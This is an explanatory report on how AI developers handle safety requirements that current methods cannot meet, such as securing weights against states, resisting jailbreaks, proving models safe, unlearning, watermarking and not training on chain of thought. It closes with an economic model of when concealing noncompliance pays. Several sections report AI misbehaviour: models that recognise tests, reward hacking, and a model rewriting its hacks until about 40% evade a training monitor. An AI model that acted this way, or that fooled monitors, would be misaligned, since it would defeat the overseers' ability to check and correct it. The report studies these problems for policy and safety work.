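# How AI developers respond when safety requirements exceed what available methods can achieve

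## What it means for a safety requirement to exceed the available methods

Safety requirements are conditions that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) must satisfy before or while it trains, uses or releases a model. Some come from law, and others from policies that developers wrote and published themselves. Occasionally, no one knows how to meet a requirement in full. Suppose a company has promised to protect its most capable model from theft by state-backed hackers. It has to guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's restrictions. The model will be ready in six months, and the company's security staff report that they can find no way to keep a determined intelligence service out by then.

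A feasibility gap is the difference between a safety requirement and what available, permitted methods can deliver or prove. Older industries, such as vehicle manufacturing, also have these gaps. In AI, a particular cause is that developers write rules for models that do not exist yet and learn only later whether anyone can build the safeguards they specified.

### Kinds of feasibility gap

Sometimes no method exists for meeting a safety requirement. This is nearly the case for loss of control, in which a model acts outside the direction of the people running it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the safety policies of twelve companies and found that, for this risk, most described open research directions in place of safeguards.

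In other cases engineers know roughly what to build but cannot build it by the deadline. A secure data centre that takes two years to build can't protect a model due in six months. Sometimes the method is ready but the firm won't accept its drawbacks. A company might refuse to keep its model weights on an isolated network, for instance, because its own researchers would then work far more slowly. Sometimes the only method that works is forbidden. A developer might catch a customer who spreads a weapons project over months of innocent-looking questions if it kept every conversation, but its contracts require it to delete them after thirty days.

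The last gap is that a company may meet a requirement but be unable to show it. Two entries in Anthropic's public history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2023) describe this difficulty. Its first policy mentioned a safety buffer sized for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company wrote that it could not make confident predictions about such a buffer with its techniques and had relied on rough ones. In February 2026, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

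These kinds of gap overlap. An AI safety requirement usually applies before a model with a certain ability is trained or goes on sale, rather than by a fixed date, so the company can move the deadline by changing its own schedule. A lack of time then becomes a problem of cost, because the company can wait if it accepts what it would lose while its competitors carry on. Outsiders will often struggle to tell an impossible safeguard from an expensive one, and a company has a reason to describe an expensive safeguard as impossible.

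### Responses, and what counts as concealment

The company that cannot protect its model as promised could try to invent a defence that works. It could instead rewrite its promise, as Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, or reinterpret the promise so that existing practice satisfies it, for example by deciding that "state-backed hackers" never included spies among its own employees. It could seek an exemption, which is permission from the rule-maker not to meet the requirement, in full or for a time. It could halt, which means stopping or postponing training, internal use or release. Or it could go ahead and conceal the shortfall.

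A company may combine several of these responses. For example, it might halt for a month while it develops a new method, then narrow the requirement to what that method can achieve. If the company set the requirement itself, getting an exemption is nearly equivalent to rewriting the requirement, because the company makes both decisions.

Concealment means knowingly giving a regulator, an auditor or the public a false or misleadingly incomplete picture of compliance. The definition is strict on purpose. Plenty of failures to comply involve no deceit, and a count of concealment that took them in would be worthless. Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy, published in October 2024, supplies mild specimens. The company had finished one round of tests three days after the permitted interval ran out, which is lateness. The policy's wording left unclear whether a change to one set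 of tests also required a change to the policy, which is vagueness. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers. A developer that tests in this way can underestimate its model without knowing it, and what it then reports in good faith is false through ignorance. Anthropic disclosed all of these shortcomings, so none of them was concealment. (The review is the company's own account, and it cannot settle whether there was more to tell.)

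Omissions are harder to classify. A company that labels a redaction doesn't mislead readers about compliance, because they know something is missing. It does mislead them if it presents a report as complete but leaves out a test it knows the model failed. It also misleads them if it chooses a weak test because it expects to fail a stricter one and then presents the result as thorough, whereas a company that never thought of the stricter test is only ignorant.

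### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Most requirements on frontier models began as voluntary promises. A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put its own framework into effect that September. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that twelve companies had published one.

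A typical framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. OpenAI's framework has two for each category of risk it tracks. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary company, gives a fuller illustration. One of its thresholds is the ability to solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing a model with this ability, the company must secure the model's weights to SL3, a level on the research institute RAND's security scale that is meant to stop most malicious attackers. Before releasing the model, the company must verify the identity of customers who want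 to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that the safeguards in the example may not be enough for the corresponding risks.

Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey contain conditions for halting a release when safeguards fall short, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Meta's, for instance, commits the company to stop development if a model reaches the framework's critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

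Many frameworks are also too vague for anyone to measure a gap against them. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the scores reflect what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. The frameworks' wording is more relevant here than their scores. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and most attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major actions like pausing development. Such phrases make it hard to measure how far a company has fallen short of its commitments.

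Frameworks spread in large part because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, directly addresses feasibility gaps. Each company sets thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below those thresholds and, "in the extreme", it commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can achieve that. The companies are therefore promising a result and agreeing to halt if they can't achieve it. But the commitments are voluntary. The companies choose the thresholds with input from governments and others, and they may change their approach as the science develops if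 they publish their reasons.

### California's SB 53

California made the framework a legal duty with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which was enacted in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

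Such a developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations and the protection of unreleased weights. These duties focus on catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, by default every three months, and report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them.

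SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework but sets no level of safety that the framework must meet. The company in the opening example promised to protect its weights against nation-states, so it breaks the law by going ahead without that protection. If it had promised only modest protection, California could hold it only to that. A developer may also lower its promise. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, and the act sets no standard for the justification. The act has no procedure for waiving the framework, but developers have little need for one because they can easily rewrite the framework.

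The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. It excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so the ban goes somewhat beyond concealment and can cover honest but careless falsehoods. But only the state's Attorney General can sue, and courts can impose at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a company starts to count as large. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and the amendments that lowered it also added the good-faith exception. Stelling and colleagues also consider it legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, and vague drafting can only make that less clear.

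### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate risk as well. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers can fulfil their duties by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and which appeared in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that providers may demonstrate compliance by other means. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

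The Code requires more than California does. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories agree to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if its systemic risks are "acceptable". If they are not, the company must mitigate them and reassess the model before proceeding, and where necessary it must restrict the model, withhold it from the market or recall it. The Code thus requires a result, but the company writes the criteria for what is acceptable. It must build in a safety margin and give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a detailed justification for each model.

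The Code requires signatories to keep risk acceptable, and it also repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Almost by definition, existing methods can meet the state-of-the-art requirement, but they may not be enough to keep risk acceptable. A signatory that has applied the best available methods and still finds the risk too high must not proceed.

The Code also makes some allowance for companies that honestly fall short. Signatories record any departures from their own frameworks, with the reasons, and draw up plans to remedy those that might recur. A company may deliver its report on a model up to 15 business days late if it files an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

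Fines are much larger than in California. The European Commission's *Article 101*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches, including giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to its requests, so here too providers are liable for carelessness as well as concealment. The Commission considers the provider's commitments under the Code when setting the amount.

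Even so, whether the opening company has a gap under the Code depends largely on how it writes its "Security Goal". Each signatory uses this goal to name the attackers it means to withstand. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors", given what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later. This requirement does not name state-backed hackers. A company would have to either find a way to stop them or leave them out of its goal and persuade the AI Office that it does not expect them.

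## AI safety requirements that cannot be met today

### Protecting weights from the most capable states

Like the company in the opening example, no real developer can credibly promise to keep a determined intelligence service away from its model weights. The usual standard is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. SL1 and SL2 deal with amateurs and opportunistic professionals. SL3 should stop criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, the kind they can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

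A developer at SL5 would store its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world and guard them as governments guard top-secret material. It would make its own hardware and software or buy them only from extremely reliable suppliers. An attacker would face eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. RAND concluded that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND deliberately avoided measures that require novel research, so the obstacle is mostly engineering, time and money. A large engineering problem is still unsolved, because a model that answers customers over the internet cannot sit on an isolated network. RAND called for more research and development on running such a model at SL5.

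RAND based these levels on interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore a best guess about what would be enough.

Anthropic faced this problem with the safety policy it replaced in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the replacement, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people generally took the old policy to require protection from state-backed programmes once models reached certain abilities in weapons development or AI research. The company's leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would reach those abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially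 for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He calls the goals "not close to achievable". He is not a neutral source, since he had pushed for the change for about a year, but RAND had reached much the same view of the security problem two years earlier.

Companies do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Guarding against employees is difficult even at SL3. Karnofsky reports that some of his colleagues thought Anthropic's own third-level standard required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic for the time the company had.

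Some public work on the gap has begun. The team behind RAND's levels has proposed a national sprint towards SL5 in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. In July, the US standards agency NIST published a draft gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). Another RAND report extends the levels to the know-how behind AI models, which is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

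### Resisting every attempt at misuse

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. In a related attack called prompt injection, the attacker places hostile instructions in a web page or an email, and a model follows them when it reads the text on someone else's behalf.

To address jailbreaks, Anthropic's policy required models above a certain threshold to have safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which comes closer to addressing prompt injection, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Neither text sets an acceptable failure rate, and no developer can reduce the rate to zero.

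The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, in every system it examined. But the effort required had risen sharply. Its testers needed about 10 minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

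Karnofsky describes Anthropic's defences as a partial success. The company's policy had pushed its researchers to develop classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Many departments then had to keep the classifiers running cheaply, deal with customers whose innocent requests the classifiers blocked, and get partner companies to apply the same rules. He doubts whether the result was worth the effort. The protection is strong only on a few subjects, and he wonders whether moderate protection on many subjects would have been better.

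Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), are more pessimistic. They write that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of a model's release, and they see no principled reason to expect this to change. Seven hours still falls within that range. But a defence that takes an expert a working day to break will deter many people whom a ten-minute defence would not. Developers are therefore closer to meeting a requirement to limit the number of successful attackers, though no closer to meeting a requirement to stop all of them.

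The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers might never fully eliminate prompt injection, because language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read. It advised designers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. Anthropic reported one of the better results in November 2025, when hostile instructions succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 as it browsed the web. The company described even this rate as a meaningful risk.

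### Showing that a model is safe

Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers can fail to draw out its full ability. Yet in early 2025, Anthropic's policy, as quoted by Collman and colleagues, required "an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away".

Developers could easily argue that the risk was low while models failed simple tests, but this became much harder in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models that year because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic, one of these companies, switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, the company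 still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomised trial.

Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for the situation in which a developer can make neither a good case that a risk is low nor a broadly convincing case that it is high. He expects developers to remain there for a long time. Whether they may continue in the meantime depends on how the requirement is worded. A developer in the grey zone may continue under a rule to stop when the model is dangerous, but with the same evidence it has to stop under a rule that allows it to continue only when it has shown the model to be safe.

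It is harder still to show that a model has no harmful disposition, such as a tendency to deceive its operators. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which has made reliable testing before release harder. The news site Transformer reports in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) that Anthropic researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity to study Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, the tools indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, although it had not written this in its reasoning.

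Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview is a good example of what a developer can now show. The company largely stopped arguing that its model was too weak to cause harm. It accepted that the model might manage every task in its risk scenarios, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Its case depended instead on whether the model could do these tasks secretly and whether signs of bad behaviour would have appeared during training.

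To check the second point, Anthropic gave its training monitor examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. The monitor caught about 90% of the hacks often enough to have raised a serious alarm. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite some of the reliably caught examples to disguise the hacks. After one attempt, all of them still triggered the alarm. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% escaped detection. Anthropic considers this condition unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

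The company concluded that its training process provided "moderately strong" protection, but acknowledged that it had not known how risky the model was when it first used it internally. The most worrying behaviour had appeared in complex internal use rather than in the company's tests, which counts against relying on such tests to prove that a model lacks a disposition.

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical estimates of total risk, with an allowance for dangers nobody has thought of, as some mature industries do. They accept that some of these numbers would be guesses. Publishing guesses would let outsiders see where they disagree with a developer, but would not supply the missing evidence.

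### Erasing personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company correct inaccurate data about them and, in many circumstances, erase their data. The company must act "without undue delay". This is simple in a database, where the company can find the record and change it, but a trained model has no such record. Training spreads information about a person across billions of weights that also encode everything else the model has learned.

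The Austrian privacy group noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. Blocking hides the information from users but does not remove it from the model.

Training the model again without the person's data would certainly work, but RAND's report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so no company will do this for individual requests. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. These methods often hide knowledge without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were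 supposed to have lost. Compressing the models, a routine step that makes them cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) reported that as few as 16 steps of further training undid leading unlearning methods. Neither study involved real erasure requests, so the results show that the technique is weak, but not how often a company would fail to erase a particular person's data.

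How much the law demands is also unsettled. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data, in which case filtering a model's answers might be enough to comply. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took the stricter view that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and that it qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Current methods fall far short of what the law requires under the Board's reading, but may come close to meeting it under Hamburg's.

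### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect that they are synthetic. The marking must be robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", so the duty is limited to what existing methods can achieve.

One common way to identify AI-generated content is a watermark, a pattern that people don't notice but a detector can find. Adding one is no longer difficult. Google DeepMind tested a text watermark on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini models and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked responses about equally. Making the watermark survive is still difficult. Good image watermarks withstand ordinary cropping and compression but do much worse against deliberate removal. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that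 reduced detection rates to at most 43% across seven image watermarking schemes. The winning team in a 2024 removal contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, erased 95.7% of the watermarks with little damage to the images. Text watermarks are more fragile, since a thorough paraphrase or a translation can destroy the pattern.

The first draft of an EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content, published in December 2025, called for providers to combine several techniques because no single one is sufficient. Combining them will help marks survive careless editing, but it can't do much to stop someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer from turning the marking off.

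### Clean reasoning without training on it

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use automated monitors to search this text for signs of misconduct, so they need a model whose reasoning looks clean because the model has nothing to hide. They undertake not to use the most direct method of getting clean reasoning, which is to penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning looks bad, because such training can teach the model to hide its intentions.

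Both leading developers have publicly endorsed this approach. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's testing, to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to monitor reasoning as an important part of the company's safety strategy.

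Both companies have also broken the rule by accident. The breaches occurred in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. To obey the rule, the developer must hide the reasoning from the scorer. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an error had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's attempts. The affected tasks involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and technical problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the exposure changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it considers it plausible that the model's ability to keep secrets was affected.

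Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of misaligned AI, lists two earlier incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). Scorers had seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid this. For Opus 4.6, an error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic reported that small error in the model's system card while the much larger one went unnoticed. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report does not depend much on monitoring the model's reasoning, so the company may have given this rule less attention than others.

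OpenAI discovered its breach when it built an automated scanner and ran it on past training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), the affected scorer had handled 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the scores or on how easily monitors could read the model's reasoning, and concluded that serious damage was unlikely.

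Redwood mostly agreed, but described how these checks could miss real harm. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the scorer had marked down only those, the penalty would have applied to about 15 attempts in every million. That is too few to move an average score, but the training might still have taught the model to stop mentioning the wish. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their justification. The company also would not publish how much reinforcement learning it had done, because the figure is commercially sensitive. Without it, outsiders cannot judge how strong the pressure on the model was.

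No outsider could have discovered either breach from the finished models. The error was in private training code, and a model that has learned to leave something out of its reasoning looks much like one that had nothing to leave out. Before OpenAI disclosed its breach, Redwood had praised it, in an article on Anthropic's errors, for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training.

The check is easy for someone inside the company. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of what the scorer receives. If 8% of attempts expose the reasoning, the chance that all 100 examples look normal is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would miss a breach affecting 0.01% of samples 99 times out of 100, so a company also needs automated scans like OpenAI's. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken one person at Anthropic a couple of weeks.

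Even perfect compliance would leave some training pressure on a model's reasoning. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in its early stages on transcripts from older models, and some of the earliest models in that lineage had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood also notes that training on a model's final answers can affect how it reasons.

| Requirement | Kind of gap | Current best | Is the gap narrowing? |
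|---|---|---|---|
| Protect weights from the most capable states | Too little time, high cost, some missing engineering | Roughly SL2 to SL3, by one informal estimate | Slowly at best |
| Resist all misuse and hostile instructions | No complete method | Over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from 10 minutes; about 1% success for prompt injection in one developer's tests | Yes for the cost of an attack; no for complete protection |
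| Show that a model lacks a dangerous ability or disposition | Developers cannot prove it | "Moderately strong" protection from training, in Anthropic's own judgement | No; testing has become harder |
| Erase or correct personal data in a model | The sure method costs too much, and cheaper ones are unreliable | 21% of the targeted knowledge retained, 83% after compression | Little sign of it |
| Mark content so that the mark survives editing | No method withstands deliberate removal | 43% detection at best after a strong attack on images | For ordinary editing only |
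| Keep reasoning clean without training on it | The most direct method is forbidden | Accidental exposure of 8% of attempts at Anthropic and 1.5% at OpenAI | Partly, through automated scans |

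## How a developer weighs concealment, halting and disclosure

Suppose the company in the opening example reaches its release date and still can't protect its weights from theft by state-backed hackers. It can halt until it has a defence, tell the regulator and ask to carry on, or release the model and hide the shortfall. Economists analyse such choices with a standard approach that they developed for ordinary criminals, tax evaders and polluters. Becker (1974) assumed in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

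### The break-even chance of discovery

Let D be the cost of halting, F the penalty if the regulator discovers a hidden violation, and p the chance that it does. Halting costs D for certain. Concealment costs nothing if it works. If it fails, the company pays the penalty and has to halt as well, which costs F + D. The expected cost of concealment is therefore p(F + D), and concealment is cheaper than halting when

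p(F + D) < D, which is the same as p < D/(F + D).

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) uses a similar structure for requests to delete data from a model. An operator that fails an audit pays a fine and must still remove the data, which makes its model less useful.

As an illustration, suppose a developer has annual revenue of $70 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to this amount, but the figure is unconfirmed. Suppose a halt would cost 2% of revenue, or $1.4 billion, which is about a week's revenue, and the fine would be 3% of turnover, the maximum under the EU AI Act, or $2.1 billion. The break-even chance of discovery is 1.4/(2.1 + 1.4), or 40%. If the company thinks the regulator is less likely than that to find out, it expects to save money by concealing the gap. With a fine of $1 million, California's maximum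 for a single violation, the break-even chance is above 99.9%.

The break-even chance would also be 0.4 for a much smaller company, because the cost of the halt and the EU fine are both percentages of revenue. That chance depends heavily on the cost of the halt, as the table shows for the same developer. The last column gives the fine, D(1 − p)/p, that would make concealment as expensive as halting if the chance of discovery were 0.3.

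| Cost of halting | Break-even chance, 3% fine | Break-even chance, $1 million fine | Fine needed when p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of revenue ($1.4 billion) | 0.40 | 0.9993 | $3.3 billion (4.7% of revenue) |
| 10% of revenue ($7 billion) | 0.77 | 0.9999 | $16.3 billion (23%) |
| 50% of revenue ($35 billion) | 0.94 | Above 0.9999 | $81.7 billion (117%) |

Holden Karnofsky thought Anthropic might have needed to pause for years to meet its old security goals. Even with the EU's maximum fine, concealing a gap that large would cost more than such a pause only if discovery was nearly certain.

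### Larger fines and stricter rules

If regulators seldom catch offenders, they can raise the fine to compensate. FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives the usual formula, in which the fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. For a harm of $1,000 and a 25% chance of detection, the fine is $4,000. An offender then pays $1,000 on average, and goes ahead only if the gain is larger than the harm. Becker took the argument further. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) restate his conclusion that a regulator should set the highest possible fine and inspect less often, because inspections cost money and fines do not.

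This reasoning works only if offenders can pay. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the largest possible sanction, which might be everything the offender owns, is at least as large as the harm. An AI catastrophe could do more damage than any developer could pay for, and California and the EU cap fines far below what a large developer could afford.

Becker also assumes that offenders cannot change the regulator's chance of success. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let offenders spend money to reduce it, and found that the highest possible fine was then not always the best one. The worked example suggests that this is because a larger fine gives offenders more reason to pay for secrecy. Cutting the chance of discovery from 0.3 to 0.2 would save the developer an expected $350 million, or $770 million if the fine were three times as large.

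Firms do seem to spend money in this way. Heyes (1994) cites extensive anecdotal evidence that companies have made it harder for environmental inspectors to inspect them. An AI developer could do the same by keeping fewer records of its tests or restricting what outside evaluators may see. Warning a company of an inspection may make this easier. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* concludes that the maximum fine is best when inspections are a surprise, but that a lower fine may be better when the regulator announces them.

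Stricter rules can also reduce compliance. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1979 that an agency without the resources to enforce its standard fully should usually choose a looser one than it would if everyone complied. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, notes that their model has a lump-sum penalty, which is the same for small and large violations. Suppose a stricter security rule triples the cost of halting in the worked example to $4.2 billion, while the fine stays at $2.1 billion. The break-even chance of discovery rises from 0.4 to 0.67, so a developer that put its chance of discovery at one half would switch from halting to concealing. It would also have no financial reason to keep the concealed violation small.

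Jones shows that the case for looser standards depends on how the penalty varies with the violation. For example, if the fine were always one and a half times the cost of halting, the break-even chance would stay at 0.4 however strict the rule became. The European Commission can vary its fines, but only up to the 3% limit. Once a fine reaches that limit, a more serious violation doesn't increase it.

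### What determines the chance of discovery

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to estimate p for a company that handles personal data. An auditor inspects 8 of the company's 20 controls and notices a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular deficiency is 8/20 × 0.8, or 0.32, in one audit and 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.69, over three annual audits. If the developer in the worked example faced one such audit, concealment would still be cheaper than halting. A second audit would raise the chance of discovery to 0.54 and make halting cheaper.

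The paper recommends improving detection and choosing better what to inspect, rather than adding auditors, partly because automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat. In its example, however, perfect detection would raise one audit's chance of finding the problem to only 40%, and adding a second ordinary audit would raise it further. Better targeting could do more, because an auditor who always inspected the deficient control would find the problem 80% of the time.

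The calculation also treats each audit as an independent attempt. If an auditor misses a violation because the company never gave access to the evidence, next year's audit will probably miss it too. For example, repeated audits of the finished models would not have exposed the accidental training on reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI.

In other models, someone has to choose whether to check. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators choose whether to enforce the rules while developers choose whether to comply. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators, who must decide whether to commit the substantial resources needed to check a developer's claims. If checking takes too many resources, the chance of discovery can be low even when the regulator has every power it needs.

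Developers can influence this chance because they control much of the evidence. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that decides how easy its product is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers buy the product only if it meets a minimum level of auditability, and the regulator needs evidence to impose most penalties. The vendor provides only that minimum, because more openness would cost money and make a penalty more likely. Customers who would find it expensive to switch suppliers also monitor the product less, since they can do little with what they find. Even less evidence then reaches the regulator.

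Burnat and Davidson illustrate the model with invented numbers. If the vendor makes no effort, the chance of harm is 0.60. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it to 0.37. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero.

Reaching zero is possible only because the vendor can afford complete safety. As safety becomes more expensive in the model, the same enforcement produces less of it. If no method worked at any price, audits and fines could not make the product safer, but they could make it so unprofitable that the vendor withdrew it. Better audits therefore pressure a developer facing a true feasibility gap to halt, but do not help it comply.

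### When reporting costs less than hiding

Kaplow and Shavell extend Becker's model by letting an offender report its own violation, pay a smaller sanction r, and avoid inspection. They assume that offenders care only about their average outcome and that an inspection always reveals the truth. If the authority inspects with probability p and imposes a sanction s on offenders it catches, an offender reports when r is no more than p × s. Setting r at exactly p × s deters as many violations as before and saves the authority money, because it no longer has to inspect offenders who report themselves.

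In the worked example, s is the fine plus the cost of the halt, or $3.5 billion. If p is 0.3, the expected cost of concealment is $1.05 billion, while halting costs $1.4 billion. The developer will report the gap if doing so costs less than $1.05 billion in total. It would probably report to a regulator that fined it $300 million and let it continue under conditions costing another $500 million. If reporting automatically triggered the halt, reporting would cost at least $1.4 billion and the developer would stay silent.

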